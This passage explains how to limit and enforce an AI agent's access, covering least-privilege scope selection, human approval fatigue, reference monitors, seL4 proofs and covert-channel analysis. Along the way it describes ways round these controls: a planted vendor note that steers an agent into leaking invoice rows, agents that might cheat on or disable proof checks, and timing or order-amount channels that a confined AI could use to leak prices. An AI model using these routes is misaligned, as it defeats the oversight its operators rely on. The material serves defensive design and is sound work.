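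Surapani and colleagues list several places to narrow an agent's access: the tools it can see, the tools it can use at the current step, the arguments it can give them, the output it gets back, and what it passes to helpers. Output is easy to forget, but if the comparison needs only prices and quantities, a trusted program could extract them from the contracts and withhold everything else. Surapani and colleagues also warn about systems that derive permissions from a task description, because the description may be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt can lead to broader permissions than the user intended.

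It is also easy to forget how long access lasts. *CreepScope* (2026), a paper on access that agents keep after using it, distinguishes approving each access from keeping privilege low over a whole run. In the example plan, the AI system could give up its contract references after writing the summary and before opening any web page. Text on a page then couldn't get it to read another contract, though anything it had already read would still be in its conversation.

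### Computing the smallest grant for a plan

For online services, software can do much of the matching. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one program to act on their account with another service. Each service groups its operations, called methods, into bundles called scopes. Users grant access by scope, so an agent that needs one method gets every method in the bundle.

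Under MiniScope an agent starts with no permissions and submits its plan as a list of calls. A solver then chooses scopes. Let x(v) be 1 if it chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't. It minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that at least one chosen scope covers each call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it authorises.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse result for the whole plan. Suppose a plan makes two calls, x and y, and each scope's weight is the number of methods it covers. Scope P covers x and two other methods, so its weight is 3. Scope Q covers x, y and two other methods, so its weight is 4. Choosing call by call gives P for x and Q for y, with a total weight of 7. The solver chooses only Q, with a weight of 4. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods have more than one route to authorisation.

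If the plan needs scopes that the agent lacks, MiniScope prompts the user to grant them. The user can refuse or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks every call against the granted scopes.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on nine connectors, the links through which ChatGPT and Claude use other services. Six requested access to more methods than their tools needed:

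| Connector | Methods requested | Methods needed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and calendar connectors were built only to read emails and events, but their permissions also covered changing and deleting them. The vendors may have fixed this since 2025.

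Language models were worse than the solver at choosing scopes. The proprietary models that Zhu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, matched the solver's answer in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and the open-source models did so in 20 to 34 percent. The solver and the checks added only 1 to 6 percent to the running time. The evidence on user effort is weaker because no real users took part. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the system needed confirmation for 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

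MiniScope would help little with the three suppliers in the example plan. Permission to send a Slack message typically covers everyone in the workspace, and MiniScope doesn't narrow it to one recipient. Zhu and colleagues describe limits on individual recipients as a possible extension, but they kept the permissions broad because they expected users to tire of detailed requests.

The solver's cost function also hides a choice. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, calls one grant smaller than another only if the larger one permits everything the smaller one does. By that definition, a task can have several smallest grants, none of which contains another. Xu built tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Between 29.8 and 33.3 percent of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, had no single smallest grant,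 compared with 3.2 percent of the main set of Google tasks. (Real agents may meet such tasks more or less often.)

In one of Xu's examples, either of two scopes is enough to read a project's description in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One covers 286 methods in 10 services, including methods that change data. The other is read-only but covers 565 methods in 27 services. A solver that counts methods, as MiniScope's does, would choose the smaller scope, even though it can change data. A company more worried about damage than about snooping would want the read-only scope.

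Xu also had six frontier models choose between grants. In 99.0 percent of 1,708 decisions, they picked one that could not be trimmed further. But in 22.1 percent, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, which include the number of write operations and the number of services the grant can reach. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems right because the choice depends on which risks concern that person most.

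### Choosing a less intrusive plan

Zhou and Zhang point out that even a perfectly trimmed plan may be needlessly intrusive, because trimming doesn't consider alternative plans. They compare two ways to write a report. One processes approved records on a local computer, while the other retrieves a broader set of data and sends it to an outside analysis service. The outside plan may need all of its permissions, so a solver would remove none of them, even though the local plan produces an equally good report and discloses less.

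They therefore want the comparison to happen when the agent chooses its plan. Let Π be the set of plans that achieve the goal well enough, A(π) the permissions that plan π requires, and G the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should choose

π ∈ Π such that A(π) ⊆ G.

If several plans qualify, the agent should weigh how much access and disclosure each requires, what it costs to run, and how much work it makes for the user. If the agent finds none, it can propose a specific extension of the grant, offer a more modest result, or ask for clarification.

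The condition is only as strict as G. If the company has given the AI system an employee's login, G includes everything the employee can do, and the intrusive plan passes. The reviewer therefore still has to reduce G to the access the task needs.

A hostile planner has no reason to mention a less intrusive plan. Even an honest planner may miss one, because systems usually enforce privilege when a plan runs and give the planner no signal about it beforehand, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* observes. In Drexler's open agency model, several AI models propose competing plans, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on one planner for alternatives.

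Some plans can't be ranked at all. Suppose that one plan for comparing supplier prices needs the company's confidential payment history, but keeps everything on the company's computers. Another never touches the payment history, but sends the contract prices to an outside service:

- A(local) = {read contracts, read payment history}
- A(outside) = {read contracts, send prices to the service}

Neither set contains the other, and each plan has two permissions, so counting them doesn't help. If G contains only one of the sets, that decides between the plans. Otherwise somebody has to decide whether it is worse for the AI system to see the payment history or for an outside firm to see the prices. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such plans together with their tradeoffs, rather than putting them in a single ranking.

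### Trimming the example plan

Suppose the company first set up the example plan in the easiest way, by giving the AI system permission to read the whole contracts folder, which holds 300 files, and a mail credential that can send anything to anyone.

The reviewer starts with the rented machine. No step needs it, because comparing prices in 40 contracts is a small job that the machine the AI system already runs on can do. Removing the rental saves at most $200, but it also removes the default identity that could have opened the payroll file. The reviewer should check that the existing machine doesn't have an equally powerful identity.

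Next, the reviewer replaces the folder permission with 40 read-only file references. Somebody should pick the files by contract number, because a program that opened everything in the folder would also open any payroll spreadsheet that had ended up there. The reviewer then limits email to one message to each of the three suppliers and makes the purchasing permission expire after a day.

| Access | Before | Permissions | After | Permissions |
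|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | read a folder of 300 files | 1 | read 40 named files | 40 |
| Web | read suppliers' pages | 1 | unchanged | 1 |
| Computing | rent a machine for up to $200 | 1 | none | 0 |
| Email | send anything to anyone | 1 | send one message to each of three suppliers | 3 |
| Purchasing | place one order of up to $5,000 | 1 | the same, for one day | 1 |
| Total | | 5 | | 45 |

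The number of permissions has gone up from 5 to 45, but the AI system can now do much less. It can read 40 files in the company's storage instead of 300, and write to three addresses instead of any address, provided the mail service enforces that limit. A reviewer who aimed for a short list would have left the system with more access.

The reviewer has made less progress on authority. A supplier can still forward a message to the clerk, so the arrangement-only bound on spending drops just $200, from $55,200 to $55,000. Lowering it much further requires changing what the clerk can do.

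Another alternative is for the AI system to draft the purchase order and an employee to place it. This removes the purchasing permission, leaving 44, but protecting the $5,000 then depends on the employee reading the draft properly.

### How well people review requests

Early evidence on this comes from Android phones, which at the time listed an app's permissions just before installation and let the user accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3 percent of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed, and 42 percent of the laboratory group didn't know that permissions existed. The researchers themselves misunderstood the camera permission when they wrote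 a question about it. They assumed it didn't cover the photo library, and later discovered that every app could view and edit the library without any permission.

Although some of the laboratory results were bad, a fifth of the participants could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions.

An AI agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about such requests. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence in such surveys, so the respondents were probably less careful than they reported.

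The largest figures come from a vendor, Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93 percent for the same product. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

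Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with its own automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose. Even so, a fall from 17 to 5 percent is hard to explain without fatigue.

Approval requests are often hard to judge, even for someone who is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains.

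Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information helps. In one of their scenarios, an agent may send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the request gives no sign of a problem. Eighty volunteers, split between four versions of the approval screen, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

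| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. It is uncertain whether stating the combined effect helped, because the difference from the plain log could be chance. For violations that depended on several chained steps, each screen led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

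These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe. In real work, only one request in several hundred may be unsafe, and a reviewer who hasn't seen an unsafe one for a month will expect the next to be fine.

### Asking less often

If people's judgment gets worse with each request, letting them make reusable decisions could help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants decided on each action individually. Others first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories, such as spending money.

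The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but more overreaching actions went ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the requests came, they approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching ones, compared with 40.3 percent among people who reviewed every action individually. Some of that gap could be because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and didn't see the requests. But even counting everything that "never" blocked, 60 percent of overreaching actions (148 of 245) went ahead under the rules. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

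Reusable approvals also tend to be far too broad. By Anthropic's count, about half of its coding agent's command-line users had written a standing rule to allow shell commands. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent had rules that were nearly equivalent, such as allowing any Python program.

Reusing an approval seems safer when the approval covers a narrow, written scope. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related calls into one clearly bounded request and reusing the approval while its conditions hold. They also suggest granting access in stages. The user first authorises limited exploration, the agent looks for a plan that fits the existing grant, and any expansion needs separate approval. Some coding agents already do something similar. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode run operations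 inside an isolated environment without asking, and interrupt the user only when an operation would cross its boundary.

Some indirect evidence supports asking users to approve whole plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject many of those plans because the approach is poor rather than dangerous, but they are evidently reading them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 81.3 percent of respondents said they were more likely to grant access with clear bounds, so narrow requests shouldn't make approval much harder to get.

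In the example plan, one person should therefore approve all 45 permissions together, using the table, before the run begins. The AI would need another approval to add a fourth recipient, but not to resend a message that never left the mail service. The request to add a recipient should show what the new recipient could receive.

Requiring a person's approval during the run makes harm less likely, but it doesn't tighten a sound bound, because the person might say yes. If the AI system can ask an employee to approve a fourth recipient, the reviewer should calculate what it could do with four.

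## Making the limits hold while the plan runs

The trimmed plan has 45 permissions, and every bound computed from them holds only if something refuses all other requests. If the mail service accepts a recipient who isn't one of the three on the list, an effect that the reviewer ruled out can happen. The reviewer therefore also has to examine the mechanisms that enforce the permissions.

### Checking every access

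Anderson set three requirements for a reference monitor:

- No program can tamper with it.
- It checks every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the duty to check every access. Under Anderson's rule, if the monitor skips its checks for a program, that program becomes part of the security machinery, so it must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Suppose a nightly backup program copies all of the company's storage without going through the storage service's checks. A reviewer who relies on those checks to protect payroll now has to vet the backup program as well.

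Anderson's own example was a Honeywell computer that ran an operating system called GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system couldn't itself serve as the monitor, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

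The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the limits to hold. "Trusted" here means only that the company depends on it. For the example plan, it includes the storage, mail and purchasing services, the operating systems and hardware under them, the login system, and every administrator who can change a setting. The AI system must have no way to alter any of these. Anderson's concept also assumes that the system identifies its users correctly, that somebody protects the equipment and communication lines, and that the hardware works.

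The boundary around an AI system can fail, as it did in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. When that happens, any bound that relied on the boundary is no longer valid, even approximately, and the reviewer has to compute a new one without the part that failed. This is a good reason to keep independent limits that overlap, such as the purchasing system's limit of one order and the finance department's $5,000 cap, so that one still holds if the other fails.

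### What a monitor can and can't enforce

Even a perfect monitor can enforce only some rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered mechanisms that watch a single run of a program, step by step, and stop it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has no information about later steps or about other runs the program might have had. Let p(σ) mean that the policy accepts run σ. Schneider showed that the monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

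1. The policy judges runs one at a time: a program complies exactly when p(σ) is true for each of its runs.
2. Later steps can't repair a violation: if p(τ) is false, p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps: if p(σ) is false, it is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some i.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. (The term has nothing to do with the "safety question" about access rights.) Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The second state has no rule for a send, so the monitor stops any program that tries one. Muruaga's prohibited pairs of actions work the same way, and so does a spending cap, where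 the state is the amount spent so far.

A monitor can't guarantee a desired outcome. For example, it can stop the AI system from paying a supplier twice, but it can't make the supplier deliver. The goods might still arrive at any time after payment, so there is no step at which the monitor can declare a violation.

There are also safety properties that no monitor can enforce, because it can't stop the event that would break them. Schneider's example is a promise that nobody will wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor can't enforce because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, develops this into a general theory by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. In the example plan, the company's mail service can block an email from the AI system to the clerk, but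 it can't stop a supplier from writing to the clerk by another route, such as a letter. Any control on that route has to apply at the point where the clerk makes payments.

Information flow fails the first condition. Suppose that Alder's price is either high or low, and that a program sends Birch one of two harmless letters, A or B:

| How the program chooses the letter | Possible runs |
|---|---|
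| By tossing a coin | high and A, high and B, low and A, low and B |
| By looking at Alder's price | high and A, low and B |

Birch learns nothing about the price from the coin-tossing program but learns it from the leaky one. Every run of the leaky program is also a possible run of the coin-tossing program. A monitor that never interrupts the coin-tossing program accepts all four runs, so it never interrupts the leaky program either.

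A badly designed monitor could create the leak. If it stopped the coin-tossing program whenever the run was "high and B" or "low and A", the letters that got through would reveal the price. This can't happen with a safety property, because ruling out more runs never causes a violation.

Schneider notes that monitors described as preventing information flow enforce a stricter rule, which prevents the flow but also forbids some harmless programs. For example, a ban on writing to Birch after reading Alder's contract stops both the leaky program and the harmless coin-tossing one. This kind of strictness probably causes much of the lost usefulness in label-tracking agents.

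A tool that reads a program before it runs can do better, because it can consider all the program's possible runs together. Schneider puts compilers and theorem provers in this category, and notes that a program needs no monitor for a policy it provably can't violate. In a scheme called proof-carrying code, the program's author supplies a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the recipient checks it mechanically. This suits a reviewer who is less able than the planner, since checking a proof takes much less skill than finding one. But the scheme requires a fixed program, which an ordinary agent loop doesn't provide.

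In the example plan, monitors can enforce the three recipients, the single order, the $5,000 limit and the one-day expiry. But ensuring that Alder's price doesn't influence what Birch receives requires either an analysis in advance or one of the stricter rules.

### From an approval to a credential

A monitor can enforce a policy only on the events it recognises. Schneider warned that a ban on sending after reading does little unless "send" covers every way to send a message, including obscure ones. For example, a purchase order form usually has a comments box that the supplier reads, so a monitor that counts only emails as messages would let the AI system put Alder's prices in the comments on an order to Birch.

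Restrictions also get lost on the way from an approval to the software that carries it out, as when permission to email three suppliers becomes a general credential to send mail. Zhou and Zhang separate two duties here. The written policy has to capture what the user permits, and the running system has to enforce the written policy. In this case the policy is right and the enforcement is wrong. They write the second duty as

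α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

The symbols are easiest to read from the inside out:

- P is the approved policy.
- M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it.
- E(M(P)) is every effect that those controls allow, whether or not the agent would ever cause it.
- α translates each effect into the policy's own terms. For example, it turns a call to the mail service into "send this content to this recipient".
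- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects, or sequences of effects, that the policy permits.

Suppose the company implements the trimmed plan with 40 read-only references, a general mail credential, and a purchasing account that rejects any single order above $5,000 and expires after a day. The reviewer can test this by looking for an effect that the controls allow and the policy doesn't:

| Effect the controls allow | In the policy's terms | Permitted by the policy? |
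|---|---|---|
| Open one of the 40 files | read a named contract | yes |
| Email Alder once | one message to a named supplier | yes |
| Email a fourth supplier | a message to an unlisted recipient | no |
| Place two orders of $5,000 | two orders, $10,000 in total | no |

One such effect is enough to fail the test, and this setup has two. The double order shows why the sets sometimes have to contain whole histories, since each order is fine alone but the two together break the policy. The company could fix both problems with a gateway, a small program that holds the real credentials, counts messages and orders, and refuses everything outside the policy. The AI system would get only a reference to the gateway.

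The translation α can be wrong too. Suppose one of the three approved addresses is a mailing list with 200 members. If α counts it as one recipient, the plan passes the test and 200 people get the summary. A sound α would expand the list, or treat a message to an address it can't expand as a message to anyone. Somebody also has to turn the suppliers' names into addresses. Zhou and Zhang would let a trusted directory do that, since the directory only settles a choice the user has already permitted. A web page that gives a new address for Alder shouldn't be allowed to do this, however plausible it looks.

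A program can check the condition if the policy and the descriptions of effects are written in a simple enough language, α errs on the side of including too much, and the environment blocks unchecked routes. The word "summary" can't be checked this way, because no simple rule distinguishes a summary from a message with a price hidden in it. The enforceable policy is therefore "any text to these three addresses". The reviewer should write it that way and then decide whether it is still acceptable.

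Approvals can also become outdated between the decision and the action. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) addresses this by tying each approval to one fully specified action. For the purchase, that would mean a particular supplier, item, amount and account number. If any of these changes, the AI system needs a new decision. Each approval releases a grant that works only once. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, say their design doesn't ensure complete mediation or guarantee that the service does what the grant describes. The company that installs it has to ensure both.

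Policy engines, which are programs that decide whether a request complies with a policy, have the same gap. Cedar, a policy language that Wu and colleagues discuss, is defined precisely enough for a tool to check whether two policies are equivalent. That helps establish what a policy permits, but a correct policy has no effect if the mail service never queries the engine.

### Effect contracts for tools

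To calculate what the controls allow, the reviewer has to know what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose that every tool operation come with an effect contract, an explicit description of its possible effects. A contract for placing an order might look like this:

| | Placing an order |
|---|---|
| Resources it may use | the supplier's account record |
| Data it may send | item, quantity, price, comments |
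| Recipients | the supplier named in the order |
| Changes it may make elsewhere | one new order and a debt of up to $5,000 |

With this contract, the reviewer would not overlook the comments box, because the contract lists comments among the data that leave the company. A contract that lists effects the tool can't have is safe but blocks useful work. If the contract leaves out a real effect, the check may approve something the policy forbids.

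If an update makes the ordering tool send a copy of each order to an outside firm, the tool's contract becomes false. Zhou and Zhang want the system to reassess existing grants whenever a tool's behaviour changes, but somebody has to notice the change first. In ETDI, one of the systems in their survey, the provider signs each tool definition and gives it a version number, so a company can refuse a version it hasn't reviewed. The signature proves who wrote the definition, but a hosted tool runs on the provider's computers and can start to behave differently there while its definition stays the same.

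A stronger approach is to enforce the contract. If the ordering tool runs on the company's own machine, the operating system can block every network connection except the one to the supplier, so the update fails instead of leaking data. AgentBound, also in the survey, confines tool programs in roughly this way. The company can't do this for a hosted tool, so a cautious reviewer should treat the provider as an intermediary that might pass on anything it receives.

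### Proofs about the seL4 kernel

All of these controls run on top of an operating system's kernel, which has full control of the hardware and keeps programs apart. A flaw in the kernel may let a program get around every check above it. The strongest evidence that a kernel can enforce its limits comes from seL4, a very small kernel that uses capabilities.

The first seL4 proof was completed on July 29, 2009, after about 25 person-years of work. It shows that the kernel's C code can do only what its specification allows, which is again the subset relation. Later proofs could then be based on the much simpler specification, and their results would carry over to the code.

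*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves two theorems about access. Both start from a policy, a fixed graph whose nodes are groups of programs and data and whose arrows are the permissions between them.

- **Integrity:** whatever changes during a call to the kernel is something the policy allows the calling program to change.
- **Authority confinement:** if the permissions in the system start inside the policy graph, they are still inside it after the call.

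Both theorems hold for every call, so they hold for any sequence of calls. The running kernel therefore provably stays within the policy graph, a bound that depends only on how permissions are arranged. Sewell and colleagues first tried to prove that seL4 follows the take-grant rules, but got stuck because one kernel call corresponds to several take-grant steps, and the conditions for a later step could fail partway through the call. Comparing the system with a fixed graph avoided this problem.

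The theorems apply only to suitable policies. For example, no untrusted program may have full control over another group, and two groups that can pass capabilities to each other have to count as one. Sewell and colleagues illustrate this with a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks at a time. A full copy of Linux, with millions of lines of code, handles the traffic, and a small manager program controls which network Linux can reach. The theorems limit what Linux can change, so nobody has to read its code. They don't limit the manager, which has too much power, so it needs its own proof. In the example plan, the AI system would take the place of Linux, and the gateway that of the manager.

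*seL4* (2013), by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, proves a form of noninterference, a property of information flow. The system is divided into partitions that take turns on one processor according to a fixed schedule. Suppose two states of the system look the same to partition p, to the scheduler, and to every partition that the policy allows to send information to p. The theorem states that after the same number of steps from each state, p will still look the same in both. If the payroll file were in one partition and the AI system in another, with no permitted flow between them, the AI system's memory would be the same whatever the file contained.

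The theorem rests on these assumptions:

| Area | What Murray and colleagues assumed |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor matches the model, and no device reads or writes memory directly |
| Unproved code | The compiler, 450 lines of assembly code and the start-up code are correct |
| Configuration | The initial set-up matches the policy, and the only interrupts come from the timer |
| Surroundings | Partitions can't communicate through external devices |
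| Timing | Outside the proof, so leaks through shared hardware remain possible |

The team discovered one more condition while working on the proof. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a program could delete its own capability to learn whether another partition still had one. Nobody had explicitly considered this channel, although some of the team had worked on seL4 for years. The remedy is to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions, in a place no program can reach, so that no program ever deletes the last one.

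The integrity proof took about 10 person-months and the information-flow proof about 51. Adding the original 25 person-years brings the total to roughly 30 person-years for a kernel of 8,830 lines, or nearly one working day per line.

Some of the assumptions have since become unnecessary. A C compiler is a much larger program than seL4, and Heiser (2026) adds that it may not interpret C the way the proofs do. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, now has a tool that verifies the compiler's output if the compiler uses only moderate optimisation. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced that the confidentiality proof was complete for 64-bit Arm processors.

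Other assumptions have turned out false in places. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* describes a flaw that let one program overwrite a processor register belonging to another. The flaw affected proved configurations because the proofs assume that the kernel switches correctly between programs. For the next release, the developers audited code that the proofs don't cover and fixed a series of issues, including several that Anthropic had reported. A reviewer who relies on a proved kernel should therefore read the list of assumptions first and install the updates.

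### Proofs written with AI

Thirty person-years is far too much for most software, and until recently AI was little help. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) used a theorem from seL4 to show why such proofs were hard for language models.

By October, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had used AI agents to verify a whole kernel in 102 days (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The kernel, xv6, is a small version of Unix that students use in laboratory courses. It has 6,657 lines of code, and its proof has about 1.6 million, or some 240 for each line of the kernel. Nobody has to read the proof, because a program called Rocq checks every step. The researchers still designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

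The proof covers several things that the 2013 seL4 theorem assumed or excluded. It applies to the exact machine code that the computer loads, so the compiler doesn't need to be trusted. It also covers multiple processors running at once, devices that access memory directly, and power failures. If a user runs an unproved program in a sandbox, the theorem guarantees that the program can't corrupt the kernel or change any file except one that somebody had already opened for it. The work also exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the processor, which such proofs normally assume is correct.

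But Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't prove noninterference, so their theorem doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets. seL4's guarantee is more relevant to a reviewer who wants to keep payroll data from the AI system, though it rests on more assumptions.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports a similar change in cost. In five weeks, one person with consumer AI subscriptions directed agents that produced a chain of proofs from application code down to a processor design, which was then sent for manufacture. No human reviewed the proofs. Hickey focused on the designs and the statements that the agents had to prove. At that price, proofs may become affordable for small gateways as well as kernels. Gateway proofs would matter more for the example plan, because its limit of three recipients depends on a few dozen lines of code in the mail gateway.

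A person still has to choose the statement to be proved. An AI system could produce a flawless proof that the gateway never sends to more than three addresses, but the proof would be useless if the system could also choose the addresses.

An AI that writes the proofs might also interfere with the checking. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that write both code and proofs, any of which are assumed to be capable of making mistakes or cheating to get a passing result. The tools that guard against cheating run under the agents' own user account. They stopped the attacks that the researchers tried, but an agent that set out to disable them could do so. They therefore don't meet Anderson's requirement that no program can tamper with the monitor. A company that accepts proofs from an AI system should run the final check on a separate machine where the system has no account.

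## Finding and measuring covert channels

Even when a reference monitor checks every request correctly, the AI system can still make some choices that nobody checks. Suppose the company now sends each supplier a form with fixed wording, and a separate program fills in the quantity from the stock records. The AI system decides only when each form goes out. If it can pick any minute in an hour, and the supplier can tell the minutes apart, its choice carries log₂ 60 = 5.9 bits. Identifying one of the 40 contracts takes log₂ 40 = 5.3 bits. The AI system could therefore use the timing of one otherwise harmless form to tell Birch which contract has the lowest price, provided Birch knows which minute stands for which contract.

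The sending time is a covert channel. To claim that contract prices can't reach Birch, a reviewer has to find every such channel and either close it or work out how much information it can carry.

### The confinement problem

Lampson asked in 1973 how a customer could run a stranger's program on confidential data and be sure that it wouldn't pass the data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem. Leaks are harder for the customer to notice than wrong results because they usually leave no evidence.

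His examples of leaks fall into three groups:

- **Storage channels** use something that the operating system stores. The program might write to a file that its owner can read, but it can also leak with nothing more than permission to read. Some systems won't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The program can hold a file open or leave it closed, and its owner finds out which by trying to write to it.
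- **Legitimate channels** carry information that somebody is supposed to receive, such as the bill for the program's services.
- **Covert channels**, in Lampson's original sense, use something not meant to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine.

Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that people later began calling storage channels covert too, and this wider usage is now standard.

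The purchase order in the example plan is a legitimate channel. If the AI system can set any amount up to $5,000, to the cent, it can choose among 500,000 amounts, so its choice can carry 18.9 bits.

The simplest way to confine a program is to forbid it to call any other program, but then it couldn't use the operating system. Lampson proposed two more practical rules. Under the transitivity rule, any program that a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. For the AI system, this covers its helpers and any outside search service it uses. Under the masking rule, the customer determines everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels.

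Lampson admitted that letting customers determine their own bills seems absurd, but pointed out that purchase orders already work this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer calculates the total, and the vendor can reject the order. The company could do the same by having a trusted program calculate the amount of the order from a price list. It could also have the mail service send all three forms at 5 p.m., whatever the AI system does. Neither the amount nor the time would then carry information that the AI system chose.

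Masking works only for channels that somebody has found. Lampson thought that the number of channels in an operating system was surprisingly large but finite. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity. There is good reason to share that doubt, since seL4's developers overlooked a channel for years, until they tried to prove its absence.

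### Kemmerer's matrix of shared resources

A systematic search for covert channels is much better than guessing. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes one that needs little more than a list of the system's operations.

Suppose the company splits the AI system in two. A contract program reads the 40 contracts and reports only to staff. An email program writes to suppliers and has no access to the contracts. They may not message each other, but they run on the same machine. Both can start jobs. The contract program can also save files, and the email program can view a status page, which the operating system updates automatically.

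The reviewer makes a table with a row for each changeable property of a shared resource and a column for each operation. An R in a cell means the operation reveals something about the property, and an M means it modifies the property.

| Shared property | Save a file | Start a job | Update the status page | View the status page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free disk space | R, M | | R | (R) |
| Last job number | | R, M | | |
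| Text of the status page | | | M | R |

The R in brackets marks an indirect read. The operating system reads the free disk space when it updates the status page, so anyone who views the page learns about the free space without reading it directly. In an extra step, the reviewer adds an R for every indirect read and repeats the step until no new ones appear.

A row describes a possible channel if the contract program can use an operation marked M and the email program can use one marked R. Two rows pass this test:

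- **Free disk space.** The contract program can fill the disk or leave it alone, and the email program can see the difference on the status page.
- **Last job number.** The email program starts two jobs. If the contract program starts one in between, the email program's two job numbers won't be consecutive. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, puts the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems.

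The company can close the first channel by giving each program a fixed share of the disk and removing the total from the status page. It can nearly close the second by assigning job numbers at random, which Gligor says adds almost no overhead.

A matrix like this overestimates the number of channels, because some modifications can't be used to send messages. Gligor gives an example from Secure Xenix, a version of Unix. Starting a new process changes a counter in the table of open files. A receiver could detect a place in the table being used up, but starting a process doesn't use one. Gligor therefore calls a channel real only if somebody can describe a working way to use it. A cautious reviewer can skip this test and close every potential channel.

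The bigger danger is that the matrix omits a shared resource. If nobody lists the processor's cache, for example, the matrix won't show a channel through it, however carefully the reviewer fills in the other rows. Gligor recommends searching the source code as well as the manuals, because a search based on informal descriptions may be incomplete.

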